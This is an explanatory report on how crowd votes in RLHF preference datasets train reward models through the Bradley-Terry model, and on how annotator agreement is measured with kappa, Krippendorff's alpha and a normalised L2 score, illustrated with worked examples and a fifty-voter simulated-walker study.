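# Annotator agreement and the distribution of crowd votes in preference data for reinforcement learning from human feedback

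## What is a crowd vote, and how does it train a reward model?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its behaviour. Ordinary reinforcement learning needs a reward function, a formula that scores what the system does, and for many tasks nobody knows how to write one. Few people could describe a natural-looking walk in terms of joint angles or define a good short story, but most can compare two attempts and pick the better one. RLHF collects such choices, fits a model that predicts them, and then trains the system to score well on that model. The method began with simulated robots and Atari games and later became a standard part of training chatbots.

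The two attempts, such as two short clips of a robot or two responses to one prompt, make up a behaviour pair. The person who compares them is an annotator (a crowd worker, if hired through an open platform), and one annotator's judgement of one pair is a vote. If fifty annotators judge the same pair, their votes may be unanimous, favour one side, or split evenly. How that spread affects the trained system depends on how the votes are used in training.

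### The training loop

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes the training loop that later work builds on. The loop trains two neural networks side by side. The policy chooses actions or writes text, and the reward model gives each behaviour a numerical score.

1. The policy acts and leaves behind a stock of recorded behaviours.
2. A program draws pairs from that stock.
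3. Annotators vote on the pairs.
4. The reward model trains on the votes, adjusting its scores to predict them.
5. The policy trains to earn high scores from the reward model. Its behaviour changes, and the loop starts again with new material.

Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, ran this loop on a simulated two-legged figure that had to learn to stand, walk or run. For the first 10,000 steps, the policy explored without any information about the task. The researchers then showed each of 200 pairs of clips to 50 crowd workers, along with a description of the target behaviour, and asked which clip was the better example. They fitted the reward model to 100 of the labelled pairs, trained the policy on its scores for 20,000 steps, and then collected votes on 200 new pairs. The tenth and last round of voting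 was at step 190,000, and the policy kept training without new votes until step 500,000.

Both teams trained several reward models at once and sent people the pairs on which those models' predictions differed most, because they expected votes on those pairs to be the most useful for training. The pairs in such an experiment are therefore not a random sample of what the policy does. Christiano and colleagues called this method a crude approximation and found that it made results worse on some tasks. Disagreement among the models also has little to do with disagreement among people, since a pair on which half-trained models differ may be an easy choice for anyone watching the clips.

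*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar but looser loop, which OpenAI used to train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. A prompt might ask for a short story about a bear who goes to the beach and befriends a seal. The language model wrote between four and nine responses, and a contractor ranked them from best to worst, which gives six pairs for four responses and 36 for nine. The reward model learned from these pairs to assign a single score to any response to a prompt. OpenAI then trained the policy to write high-scoring responses, with a penalty for drifting too far from the model it started as. The company could repeat the cycle, but most of its comparisons came from models that had not yet been through the reinforcement learning step.

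The 36 pairs from one ranking all reflect one person's opinion and are closely correlated. When the team shuffled them in with the rest of the data as if they were unrelated, the reward model overfitted after a single pass. Keeping all the pairs from one prompt in the same batch prevented this.

### The Bradley-Terry model

Fitting the reward model requires a rule that connects scores to votes. The usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 as a way to rank things from paired comparisons:

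P(A ≻ B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

A and B are the two behaviours, and A ≻ B means an annotator prefers A to B. P is the probability of that vote, r(A) and r(B) are the reward model's scores, and exp is the exponential function. The logistic function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) turns any number z into a probability between 0 and 1. For a robot clip, r(A) is the sum of the predicted rewards at every time step. For a chatbot, r(A) is a single score for the response, given its prompt.

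Christiano and colleagues compare the scores to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one will beat the other. Because only the gap matters, adding 10 to every score changes no prediction. The zero point is therefore arbitrary, and Ouyang and colleagues shifted their scores so that human-written answers averaged zero.

Training then minimises the cross-entropy loss, which measures how badly the predicted probabilities fit the votes:

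Loss = −Σ ( q · ln P(A ≻ B) + (1 − q) · ln P(B ≻ A) )

The sum Σ runs over all labelled pairs, ln is the natural logarithm, and q is the pair's label, which is 1 if the vote went to A and 0 if it went to B. With a single vote for A, the pair adds 0.69 to the loss if the two scores are equal, 0.13 if A scores two points above B, and 2.13 if A scores two points below B. Each training step pushes the gap between the scores in proportion to q − P(A ≻ B), so the push grows with the prediction's error and is zero when the prediction equals the label.

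### What a vote share says about reward

Suppose that n annotators judge one pair, that they vote independently, and that each picks A with the probability the Bradley-Terry model gives. If k of them choose A, the value of P that makes those votes most likely is simply the vote share, k/n. Solving the formula for the gap between the scores gives

r(A) − r(B) = ln( k / (n − k) )

which is the log-odds of the vote share. With fifty votes the correspondence runs as follows.

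| Votes for A and B | Vote share of A | Implied reward difference |
|---|---|---|
| 25 and 25 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 30 and 20 | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| 35 and 15 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| 45 and 5 | 0.90 | 2.20 |
| 49 and 1 | 0.98 | 3.89 |
| 50 and 0 | 1.00 | no finite value |

Each vote moved adds more to the gap as the split becomes more lopsided. Moving ten votes from an even split adds 0.85 to the gap, and moving ten more adds another 1.35. A unanimous vote of 50 to 0 shows which behaviour is ahead but sets no upper limit on the gap. A larger gap always fits the votes slightly better, so the estimate is infinite.

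Real training runs need some way to limit the effect of such pairs. Christiano and colleagues assumed that an annotator answers at random 10% of the time, reasoning that people make some mistakes however obvious the choice. The predicted probability then stays between 0.05 and 0.95. The assumption also changes the reward differences implied by other votes. A vote of 45 to 5 now implies a difference of about 2.83 instead of 2.20, because some of the five dissenting votes count as mistakes. The reward difference therefore depends on the assumptions about how annotators answer as well as on the votes.

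Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) set out the standard theory's assumptions in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*. Every response has a fixed true value. Each annotator adds a personal bias to each response's value and picks the response with the larger total. Across annotators, the difference between the two biases follows a logistic distribution with the same spread for every pair. On this account, each annotator is consistent, and the randomness comes from which annotator gets the question. Sun and colleagues note that the Bradley-Terry formula also follows if the randomness comes from the act of comparison.

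A 35 to 15 vote could come from fifty people who all waver, or from 35 who firmly prefer A and 15 who firmly prefer B. The formula gives 0.85 in both cases. An even split gives zero whether the two behaviours are indistinguishable or have divided the crowd into two camps. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that the model has no separate term for disagreement, so disagreement can only shrink the gap between the scores.

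A reward model is a single network that has to fit every pair at once, usually with little data on each, so it does not solve this equation separately for each pair. Sun and colleagues contrast this with Chatbot Arena, a public site that ranks chatbots by user votes, where 130 models shared more than 1.7 million comparisons, over 26,000 per model on average. In reward modelling, each response typically appears in only one comparison, so the network must estimate its score from features it shares with other responses. The log-odds in the table are therefore best thought of as the values towards which each pair's votes pull the network.

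### From answers to labels

Annotators can often say more than "A" or "B". Christiano and colleagues let them choose the first clip, the second clip, "equally good" or "unable to compare". They coded a tie as q = 0.5, which moves the two scores closer together, and discarded pairs that annotators could not compare. Metcalf and colleagues offered the same four options.

Language model datasets more often record how much better one response is. Lambert's *Preference Data*, a chapter of an online textbook on RLHF, describes a five-point scale with a tie in the middle and an eight-point scale without one. For NVIDIA's *HelpSteer2-Preference* dataset (2024), Wang, Bukharin and colleagues used six grades, from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better", plus an option for when neither response was valid. They left out the tie to stop annotators from avoiding a choice and to make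 them look harder at small differences. Annotators who would have called a tie must now pick a side, so some of the resulting disagreement may be little more than chance.

Strength of preference differs from vote share. One annotator's "much better" describes how far apart that person places two responses, while a vote share of 0.9 means that 90% of annotators preferred the same response. Wang and colleagues included strength in the loss by multiplying each pair's loss by its strength (1, 2 or 3), which has the same effect as repeating the pair that many times. Their reward model scored 92.7 on RewardBench, a test of reward model accuracy, against 91.5 with the plain loss. But Lambert says in his lecture *On "Preferences" and Preference Data* that in practice almost everyone reduces the answers to one chosen and one rejected response, which discards the strength.

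Once several people have voted on a pair, someone has to decide how to use their votes to train the reward model. Suppose 50 annotators compare two clips: 28 choose A, 12 choose B, 7 call it a tie and 3 cannot tell. Those four counts, or the fractions 0.56, 0.24, 0.14 and 0.06, are the pair's vote distribution. Statistics of inter-annotator agreement summarize many such distributions in one number. Training can use a pair's vote distribution in three ways.

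**A majority label** keeps only the most common answer, here A, and sets q = 1. Metcalf and colleagues did this with their fifty votes and discarded a pair when "cannot tell" was the most common answer, which happened to at most 27 of the 200 pairs in a round. A 26 to 24 vote and a 50 to 0 vote produce the same majority label, so in both cases training pushes the gap between the two scores to grow without limit.

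**A soft label** sets q to the vote share, so the pull on the score gap stops when the gap reaches the log-odds of that share. The share depends on how ties are counted. Ignoring them gives 28 out of 40, or 0.70, and an implied gap of 0.85. Fang and colleagues count a tie as half a vote for each side, which gives 0.67 and a gap of 0.71. They also discard any pair with a share of exactly 0.5, although an even split is also informative, because it trains the reward model to score the two behaviours equally. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, also train on vote fractions but leave out tie votes.

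With **separate training examples**, each vote gets its own line in the dataset, so the same pair appears 28 times with A as the winner and 12 times with B. These 40 losses add up to exactly 40 times the soft-label loss for q = 0.70. A pair with 40 votes therefore counts ten times as much as a pair with 4, whereas soft labels normally count every pair once.

### Why most vote distributions are invisible

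This choice only arises when several people have judged the same pair and the dataset records their answers. Often neither is true. Ouyang and colleagues say of InstructGPT that "most comparisons are only labeled by 1 contractor for cost reasons". A single vote gives a share of 0 or 1, regardless of how a larger group would have voted. The reward model can still learn intermediate probabilities, because annotators will have voted the other way on similar pairs, but nobody can tell from the data how contested any one pair was.

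OpenAI's Reddit TL;DR dataset, in which people compare summaries of Reddit posts, has the same gap. Most of its comparisons have only one annotator, and Halpern and colleagues were left with 3,217 pairs after keeping only those with at least two votes. In other datasets, the annotators are a varied group, but no two of them judge the same item. PRISM, for example, has one participant per conversation, so Jha (2026) could not use it to compare annotators in *Whose Gold?*.

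Other datasets collect several votes per pair and merge them. *HelpSteer2-Preference* had three to five annotators per pair. Wang and colleagues kept the three answers closest to one another, averaged them and rounded to a whole number. They dropped the 10% of pairs where those three answers were more than two points apart. They also excluded from the training data another 22% of pairs that averaged out at zero, typically because annotators had chosen opposite sides (for example, two slightly preferred one response and one slightly preferred the other). The remaining pairs are disproportionately ones that annotators agreed on, and you can't tell from their overall scores who dissented. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used the same method on more than 40,000 pairs, but left the zero-scored pairs in the public release.

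Jha concludes that few preference datasets keep each annotator's label. MultiPref is one exception, with 10,461 pairs of chatbot responses and four separate votes on each pair, two from crowd workers and two from screened experts. Even four votes give only a coarse estimate of the reward difference, because they can only split 2–2, 3–1 or 4–0 if no annotator votes for a tie. A 2–2 split corresponds to a difference of 0, a 3–1 split corresponds to 1.10, and a 4–0 split gives no finite estimate.

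## How is agreement between annotators measured?

Researchers can measure agreement across a whole dataset or on a single behaviour pair. Dataset statistics estimate how closely other annotators from the same pool would reproduce the votes. The measure for a single pair ranges from evenly split to unanimous, which lets researchers separate contested pairs from clear ones. Most of the dataset statistics come from psychology, medicine and the study of news coverage, where researchers needed to know whether different people would sort the same patients or articles into the same categories.

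### Raw agreement

When two annotators judge the same pairs, raw agreement is the fraction of pairs on which they give the same answer. With more annotators, some will agree on a pair and others won't, so the usual method compares votes two at a time. Raw agreement on one pair is then the chance that two different votes on it match:

agreement on one pair = Σ nₖ(nₖ − 1) / (n(n − 1))

Here n is the number of votes on the pair, nₖ is the number for option k, and the sum runs over the options. The raw agreement of a dataset is the average of this value over its pairs.

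The rate at which two annotators agree with each other is usually lower than the majority's vote share. If 50 annotators vote 35 to 15 for response A, the majority's share is 70%, but two annotators picked at random agree only 57% of the time. A paper that reports how often annotators match the majority will therefore show higher agreement than one that reports how often they match each other, even if the votes are the same.

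Some agreement happens by chance. Artstein and Poesio point out in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* that two people who answer at random agree half the time with two options but only a third of the time with three. Chance agreement is also higher when one answer is common. *Measurement in Health and Disease*, a University of York teaching page, gives the example of doctors judging whether caesarean sections were appropriate. Two doctors who answer at random but each say "appropriate" 80% of the time will agree on 68% of cases (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2).

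### Cohen's kappa

The standard remedy is to subtract the agreement expected by chance and divide by the most that anyone could achieve beyond it:

κ = (raw agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 when agreement is perfect, 0 when it is equal to chance, and negative when it is worse than chance. Several statistics share this formula and differ only in how they estimate chance agreement.

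The psychologist Jacob Cohen published kappa in 1960 as a chance-corrected measure of agreement between two annotators who judge the same items. Chance agreement is estimated from how often each annotator uses each label. In an example from Artstein and Poesio, two people label 100 utterances as statements or requests for information, and they agree on 70. One uses "statement" 30% of the time and the other 40%, so chance agreement is 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.54 and kappa is 0.35. An older statistic, Scott's pi, pools the two annotators' answers before estimating chance. "Statement" then makes up 35% of all answers, so chance agreement is 0.545 and pi is 0.34.

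The choice between Cohen's kappa and pi matters more when annotators have opposite biases. Suppose one annotator picks the left-hand clip on 70% of pairs, another picks it on 30%, and they agree on 60% of pairs. Cohen's method gives a chance agreement of 0.42 and a kappa of 0.31, while pooling their votes gives a chance agreement of 0.50 and a pi of 0.20. If both had picked the left-hand clip half the time and still agreed on 60% of pairs, both statistics would be 0.20, so kappa is higher for the annotators with opposite biases even though they agree equally often.

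In *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, Hayes and Krippendorff (2007) consider this a serious flaw, because systematic disagreement between annotators is evidence that their data are unreliable. Artstein and Poesio agree that pooling is right for measuring whether other annotators would reproduce the data, but they see a use for Cohen's version in judging how far to trust the answers on which two people agree. For example, if an optimistic and a pessimistic analyst both recommend a stock, that is better evidence than a recommendation from two optimists. In practice, the two methods usually give similar values, and the difference shrinks as the number of annotators grows.

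### Fleiss' kappa

On a crowd platform, the same two people rarely judge every pair. *Measuring nominal scale agreement among many raters*, published by the statistician Joseph Fleiss in 1971, extends kappa to this case. Fleiss' kappa needs the same number of votes on every item, but different people can cast them. Despite its name, it generalises Scott's pi rather than Cohen's kappa, because it pools everyone's votes.

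Suppose ten annotators vote on each of four behaviour pairs. For each behaviour pair, there are 10 × 9 = 90 ordered ways to draw two of the ten votes.

| Pair | Votes for A | Votes for B | Matching draws out of 90 | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 1 | 72 + 0 = 72 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 7 | 3 | 42 + 6 = 48 | 0.53 |
| 3 | 5 | 5 | 20 + 20 = 40 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 2 | 8 | 2 + 56 = 58 | 0.64 |
| All | 23 | 17 | 218 out of 360 | 0.61 |

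1. Raw agreement is the average of the four values, 218/360 = 0.606.
2. Behaviour A received 23 of the 40 votes, or 0.575, and B received 0.425.
3. Chance agreement is 0.575² + 0.425² = 0.511.
4. Kappa is (0.606 − 0.511) / (1 − 0.511) = 0.19.

The annotators achieved about a fifth of the agreement that was possible beyond chance, even though three of the four pairs had a clear majority.

Fleiss' kappa can't measure agreement on a single pair, because it would calculate chance agreement from the same votes as raw agreement. With n votes, the formula gives −1/(n − 1) for any split that isn't unanimous, so ten votes give −0.11 whether they split 9 to 1 or 5 to 5. If the votes are unanimous, kappa is undefined because the formula divides zero by zero.

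### Which behaviour counts as A

The labels "statement" and "request" mean the same thing from one utterance to the next, but in a preference dataset "A" usually means only that a behaviour appeared first or on the left. This makes Fleiss' kappa easy to distort. If the two behaviours in the fourth pair are swapped, its votes read 8 to 2 instead of 2 to 8. The annotators' preferences are unchanged and raw agreement is still 0.61, but A now has 29 of the 40 votes, so chance agreement rises to 0.60 and kappa falls from 0.19 to 0.01.

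The swap puts the more popular behaviour first unless the votes are tied, as does a dataset that lists the chosen response before the rejected one. Kappa calculated from such a dataset will be misleadingly low. It should be calculated from the positions that annotators saw, with the left and right sides assigned at random.

Another solution is to fix chance agreement at one half. The coefficient S, which Bennett, Alpert and Goldstein proposed in 1954, does this by treating both options as equally likely. In the example, S is 0.21 both before and after the swap. Artstein and Poesio object that researchers can raise S by adding options nobody uses. That is a good reason to avoid S for long lists of categories, but it matters less for a choice between two behaviours in random positions, where even odds are part of the design.

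With balanced sides, kappa is close to twice the raw agreement minus one. If every pair also has many votes and splits in the same proportion, with a share p for the more popular behaviour, the formula reduces to

κ = (2p − 1)²

If one response in every pair gets 70% of the votes, kappa is only 0.16. Under the Bradley-Terry model, that share corresponds to a reward difference of 0.85, so votes can carry information about reward even when kappa is low.

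Very different datasets can also have the same kappa. A value of 0.20 could mean that the votes on every pair split about 72 to 28, or that the votes were unanimous on a fifth of the pairs and evenly split on the rest.

### Weighted kappa for graded answers

If annotators grade how much better one response is, "slightly better" and "much better" are closer than "much better" and "much worse". Plain kappa counts both as complete disagreements. Cohen (1968), in *Weighted kappa*, introduced a version that gives partial credit, in which the researcher chooses how much each kind of disagreement counts. The quadratic form uses the squared distance between the grades:

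κ_w = 1 − Σ (i − j)² Oᵢⱼ / Σ (i − j)² Eᵢⱼ

Oᵢⱼ is the number of items to which one annotator gave grade i and the other gave grade j. Eᵢⱼ is the number expected by chance, given how often each annotator gives each grade. A disagreement of three steps counts nine times as much as a disagreement of one step.

Weighting can change kappa substantially. Landis and Koch (1977), in *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data*, analysed the records of 149 patients in Winnipeg whom two neurologists had each graded on a four-step scale, from certain multiple sclerosis to doubtful or none. The neurologists gave the same grade to 64 patients (43%), for an unweighted kappa of 0.21. Their grades differed by one step for another 64 patients and were at opposite ends of the scale for only four. With quadratic weights, kappa for the same data is 0.52.

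Preference scales need more care because the winner changes at the middle of the scale. Suppose the six grades of *HelpSteer2-Preference* are numbered from 1 ("Response 1 is much better") to 6 ("Response 2 is much better"). Two annotators who slightly prefer opposite responses are one step apart, at grades 3 and 4. Two who prefer Response 1, one slightly and the other strongly, are two steps apart, at grades 3 and 1, and their disagreement counts four times as much. Weighted kappa can therefore be high even when annotators often disagree about which response is better. A team that trains only on the winner should also calculate agreement on which response is better.

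### Krippendorff's alpha

Real datasets often have three votes on one pair and five on the next, and neither Cohen's nor Fleiss' kappa allows for that. Krippendorff's alpha does, and it also works with graded answers. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, defines it in terms of disagreement:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the average disagreement between two votes on the same item, and Dₑ is the average disagreement between two votes drawn from the whole dataset, regardless of item. For unordered options, the disagreement is 0 if the two votes match and 1 if they don't. For numerical grades, the disagreement is the squared difference between them. For ranked categories, it depends on how many votes lie between the two ranks.

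The four-pair example has a Dₒ of 1 − 0.606 = 0.394. Two votes drawn without replacement from all 40 are split between A and B with probability 2 × 23 × 17 / (40 × 39) = 0.501. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.394/0.501 = 0.21, slightly above the Fleiss' kappa of 0.19, because its chance estimate excludes pairing a vote with itself. The difference disappears in large datasets.

Alpha handles missing votes by weighting each pair of votes on an item. An item with m votes has m(m − 1) ordered pairs, each with weight 1/(m − 1), so every vote has the same total weight regardless of how many others its item received. An item with a single vote has no pairs and is excluded. The many single-vote comparisons in InstructGPT's training data therefore cannot be used to measure agreement, and any agreement figure for such a dataset has to come from a subset that several people judged.

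Krippendorff gives an example in which four observers grade twelve items, with seven of the 48 possible grades missing. For the same grades, alpha is 0.743 if they are treated as unordered names, 0.815 if they are treated as ranks and 0.849 if they are treated as numbers. It rises because most of the disagreements are between neighbouring grades, which count for less once the order matters. A reported alpha is hard to interpret unless the paper also gives the distance measure.

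Hayes and Krippendorff recommend alpha as the standard measure of agreement for all such data. In their example, five people judged the tone of 40 newspaper articles about a political candidate, making 159 of the 200 possible judgements. Treating the four categories as ordered gives an alpha of 0.76, and treating them as unordered gives 0.48. They estimated the uncertainty by bootstrapping, which meant drawing 10,000 random samples from the comparisons and recalculating alpha for each. Even with 159 judgements, the 95% interval for the ordered version ran from 0.71 to 0.81.

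Similar intervals exist for kappa. The early formulas for its standard error seem to have overstated it, and Fleiss, Cohen and Everitt corrected them in *Large Sample Standard Errors of Kappa and Weighted Kappa*.

The design of a dataset narrows the choice of statistic.

| Statistic | Who votes | Unequal numbers of votes | Partial credit for near misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | Two or more annotators | Yes | No |
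| Cohen's kappa | The same two annotators throughout | No | No |
| Quadratic weighted kappa | The same two annotators throughout | No | Yes |
| Fleiss' kappa | Any fixed number per pair, and the people can change | No | No |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Any number, and the people can change | Yes | Yes |

### Why kappa can be low when raw agreement is high

If nearly all answers fall into one category, chance agreement is close to 1, so raw agreement can exceed it only slightly. Kappa can still reach 1 if the annotators agree perfectly, but a few disagreements can bring it close to zero. Statisticians call this the prevalence problem.

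An extreme case comes from *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026), which tests whether AI assistants apply a user's stored preferences in the right situations and set them aside in others. Each test item has two situations that call for opposite behaviour. Two annotators checked whether each of 200 sampled items was a properly controlled comparison. One accepted all 200 and the other accepted 199, so they agreed on 99.5% of items. Chance agreement was also 99.5% (1 × 0.995 + 0 × 0.005), so kappa was 0.

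The same two people also judged whether the user's preference applied in each of the 400 situations. Raw agreement was almost identical, at 99.25%, but kappa was 0.985, because about half of the answers were "yes" and chance agreement was only about 50%. They also judged whether each request was natural and answerable. One rejected three situations and the other rejected six, with no overlap. They agreed on 97.75% of the situations, slightly below the 97.77% expected by chance, which gives a kappa of −0.010. Both said yes every time when judging whether the stored preference was still valid, so kappa is undefined because the formula divides zero by zero.

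These results make more sense if kappa is read as a measure of whether two people can pick out the same exceptions, rather than as a grade for the annotators' work. Artstein and Poesio show that when one of two labels is rare and disagreements are few, kappa is close to the share of one annotator's rare labels that the other also gives. In *PairPref*, the annotators rejected nine requests between them and never the same one, so a kappa near zero fairly describes their agreement on rejections. It doesn't show that they were careless, and nine rejections are little evidence of whether they would recognise the same bad items.

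Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026) report a milder case in *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, where four language models, instead of people, labelled answers to legal questions. The labels included how well the retrieved documents supported each answer and whether the answer was correct.

| Question | Raw agreement | Chance agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
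| Did the response attempt an answer? | 99.9% | 50.1% | 0.998 |
| Do the documents support it? | 84.3% | 74.7% | 0.379 |
| Is it correct? | 94.2% | 74.7% | 0.771 |
| Is it complete? | 91.5% | 69.4% | 0.722 |

The models rated 86% of the answers as fully supported, and two raters who each did that at random would both choose "fully supported" 74% of the time. This imbalance in the ratings can't fully explain the low kappa for support, because chance agreement on correctness was just as high and kappa was twice as large. The models also disagreed more about support than about correctness.

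When Franzone and colleagues used the four models' labels to rebuild the benchmark's preference pairs, 91.7% kept the same winner and only 1.2% reversed. This is reassuring about the dataset as a whole but less so about the support labels, because support decided only 169 of the 1,220 pairs. Whether the response attempted an answer decided 957, and the models almost never disagreed about that. Agreement among language models also shows only that other models would give similar labels, and people might not.

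For preference votes, the prevalence problem mainly affects extra options such as "cannot tell" and separate yes-or-no questions about each response. It should not affect a plain choice between two behaviours in random positions, because each side gets about half the votes overall, so a low kappa there reflects split votes on individual comparisons. Reports should give raw agreement and the frequency of each answer alongside kappa, so that readers can tell whether a low value comes from prevalence or from split votes.

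### Verbal labels for kappa

Papers often translate kappa into words with a scale from Landis and Koch. The last column below, added for this report, uses the (2p − 1)² formula to show how lopsided the votes would have to be to reach the top of each range if every pair had many votes, balanced sides and the same split.

| Kappa | Label | Equivalent vote split at the top of the range |
|---|---|---|
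| Below 0 | Poor | None |
| 0.00–0.20 | Slight | 72 to 28 |
| 0.21–0.40 | Fair | 82 to 18 |
| 0.41–0.60 | Moderate | 89 to 11 |
| 0.61–0.80 | Substantial | 95 to 5 |
| 0.81–1.00 | Almost perfect | 100 to 0 |

The scale has a weak basis. Landis and Koch wrote that the divisions were "clearly arbitrary" and offered them as benchmarks for discussing their multiple sclerosis example. They gave no evidence that 0.41 differs in any important way from 0.39.

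The labels also depend on the choice of statistic. The four-pair example has "slight" agreement by Fleiss' kappa (0.19) and "fair" by alpha (0.21). The Winnipeg neurologists' agreement moves from "fair" to "moderate" when their disagreements are weighted quadratically. In *PairPref*, two annotators agreed on 99.5% of items, but their agreement counts as "slight".

Other fields set stricter standards. Krippendorff initially advised treating values above 0.8 as reliable and drawing only tentative conclusions from values between 0.67 and 0.8. He later called even 0.8 a fairly low standard. Artstein and Poesio report that most computational linguists adopted those thresholds, while many medical researchers accepted the more lenient scale. A kappa of 0.7, which is "substantial" on the lenient scale, therefore supports only tentative conclusions under Krippendorff's thresholds. A kappa significantly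 above zero shows only that annotators agree more often than chance would predict, and they may still be far from reliable.

Krippendorff's thresholds come from content analysis, where annotators follow shared written instructions and a disagreement usually means that someone misapplied them or that they were unclear. For preferences, a threshold of 0.8 would require a vote of about 95 to 5 on every pair, which few people would expect when the question is which of two stories is better. The thresholds are also a poor guide to how well a model can learn from the labels. Artstein and Poesio describe simulations by Reidsma and Carletta in which models learned well from very noisy labels if the disagreements had no pattern, but badly from much more consistent labels if the disagreements had a pattern the model could pick up.

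Comparisons between preference datasets are better without verbal labels for kappa, because its value, the number of options, the treatment of ties and the raw agreement are more informative.

### Agreement on a single pair

To decide which pairs were contested in the simulated walker experiment, Metcalf and colleagues gave each pair a normalised L2 score, which measures how far the pair's vote distribution is from an even spread over the options.

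Write the vote distribution as a list x of d fractions that add up to 1, where d is the number of options. Its L2 norm is its length in the geometric sense, ‖x‖ = √(Σ xₖ²). The shortest possible list is the even spread u, in which every fraction is 1/d and the length is 1/√d. The longest is a unanimous vote, with a length of 1. The ratio ‖x‖/‖u‖ therefore runs from 1 to √d. Subtracting 1 and dividing by the largest possible result gives a score between 0 and 1:

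score = (‖x‖/‖u‖ − 1) / (√d − 1)

The published formula appears to contain a mistake. Metcalf and colleagues multiply the bracket by √2 − 1, or about 0.41, and say that this constant keeps the score between 0 and 1. But with two options the bracket is at most 0.41, so a unanimous vote would score only 0.17. For the maximum to be 1, the constant must be the reciprocal, 1/(√2 − 1), or about 2.41. With four options, the constant should be 1.

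For a 35 to 15 vote between two options:

1. The vote distribution is 0.7 and 0.3, so ‖x‖ = √(0.49 + 0.09) = 0.762.
2. The even spread has a length of √0.5 = 0.707, and the ratio is 1.077.
3. The score is 0.077 × 2.41 = 0.19.

Other splits of fifty votes give the following values.

| Votes for A and B | Chance that two annotators agree | L2 score |
|---|---|---|
| 25 and 25 | 0.49 | 0 |
| 30 and 20 | 0.51 | 0.05 |
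| 35 and 15 | 0.57 | 0.19 |
| 40 and 10 | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| 45 and 5 | 0.82 | 0.68 |
| 49 and 1 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| 50 and 0 | 1.00 | 1 |

Both measures depend on the squares of the vote shares, so they change slowly near an even split and faster as the votes become more lopsided. A score of 0.4 corresponds to a four-to-one majority, even though it sounds low and Metcalf and colleagues describe anything below it as a weak preference. The vote share is easier to read for someone who wants to know which behaviour won and by how much.

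The score also depends heavily on which answers it includes. Metcalf and colleagues use a two-way version to measure how strongly the crowd preferred one clip, and a version with all four answers to measure agreement among annotators. The table compares the two versions. In the two-way score, a tie counts as half a vote for each clip, and "cannot tell" answers are left out.

| A, B, tie, cannot tell | Score over four options | Two-way score |
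|---|---|---|
| 50, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 0, 50, 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 35, 15, 0, 0 | 0.52 | 0.19 |
| 25, 25, 0, 0 | 0.41 | 0 |
| 28, 12, 7, 3 | 0.26 | 0.14 |

If all fifty annotators call a pair a tie, they agree completely but have no preference, so the pair scores 1 over four options, the same as a unanimous preference, and 0 in the other version. An even split between A and B still scores 0.41 over four options, because nobody chose the other two. That is higher than the 0.26 for the last row, where A has more than twice as many votes as B, so ranking pairs by the four-option score can put an evenly divided pair above one with a clear favourite.

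## What happened when fifty people judged each pair of robot behaviours?

Researchers usually test preference-based training methods with a synthetic labeller instead of people. This program adds up the simulator's own reward over each clip and votes for the clip with the higher total. Metcalf and colleagues at Apple studied whether conclusions from such tests hold for human votes, and presented their results at the AAAI conference in 2024. Because fifty people judged every pair, the experiment also shows how a crowd divides over robot behaviour and how that division changes as the robot learns.

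### The experiment

The walker's simulator, the DeepMind Control Suite, comes with a hand-written reward function for each of the three tasks (standing, walking and running). For each task, the team trained one policy on crowd votes, one on synthetic labels and, as a benchmark, one directly on the hand-written reward. The team trained all nine with the same algorithm, soft actor-critic.

The crowd judged 200 pairs in each of the ten rounds, twice as many as the reward model needed, so that enough would remain after the team discarded the pairs people couldn't judge. The team then drew ten random sets of 100 pairs to see how much a policy depended on which pairs were in its training set.

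The synthetic labeller always picked the clip with the higher total reward. It could declare a tie only if the totals were exactly equal, and it declared none in the first round.

The voters were 2,033 people in 46 countries, recruited through an internal crowdsourcing platform that required them to read English and paid them per pair. They cast an average of 138 votes each, ranging from 1 to 1,897. That average implies about 280,000 votes in total, but ten rounds of 200 pairs for three tasks, with fifty votes per pair, would need 300,000. The team's plot of kappa also shows only nine rounds, omitting step 150,000. Metcalf and colleagues explain neither discrepancy.

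Nobody could vote twice on the same pair. This kept any one person from dominating a result, but the study therefore can't measure test-retest consistency, which would help separate firm disagreement from guessing.

### How the votes spread

In the first round the walker had not yet been trained on its task, so people judged the same 200 pairs of clips for standing, walking and running. Most pairs showed unstructured movement, and people disagreed a great deal about them, with a Fleiss' kappa of about 0.1. Metcalf and colleagues call this "poor", although it counts as "slight" on the Landis and Koch scale they use. If there had been only two options and the same split on every pair, a kappa of 0.1 would correspond to votes of about 66 to 34. The comparison is rough because people had four options.

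On most first-round pairs, the more popular clip led by less than four to one, which is a crowd preference below 0.4 on the two-way L2 scale. The majority labels did not show the size of this lead, because they recorded only a winner for most pairs and a tie for the rest.

In each task, people agreed moderately on roughly 30 of the 200 pairs. Kappa across those pairs was 0.49 for stand, 0.54 for walk and 0.49 for run. People barely agreed on most of the other pairs.

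By the last round, kappa across the three tasks had risen to 0.45, equivalent to a two-way split of about 84 to 16. The pairs had changed by then, and Metcalf and colleagues suggest that later ones more often included one clip that was plainly closer to the target, so the crowd had not necessarily become better at judging.

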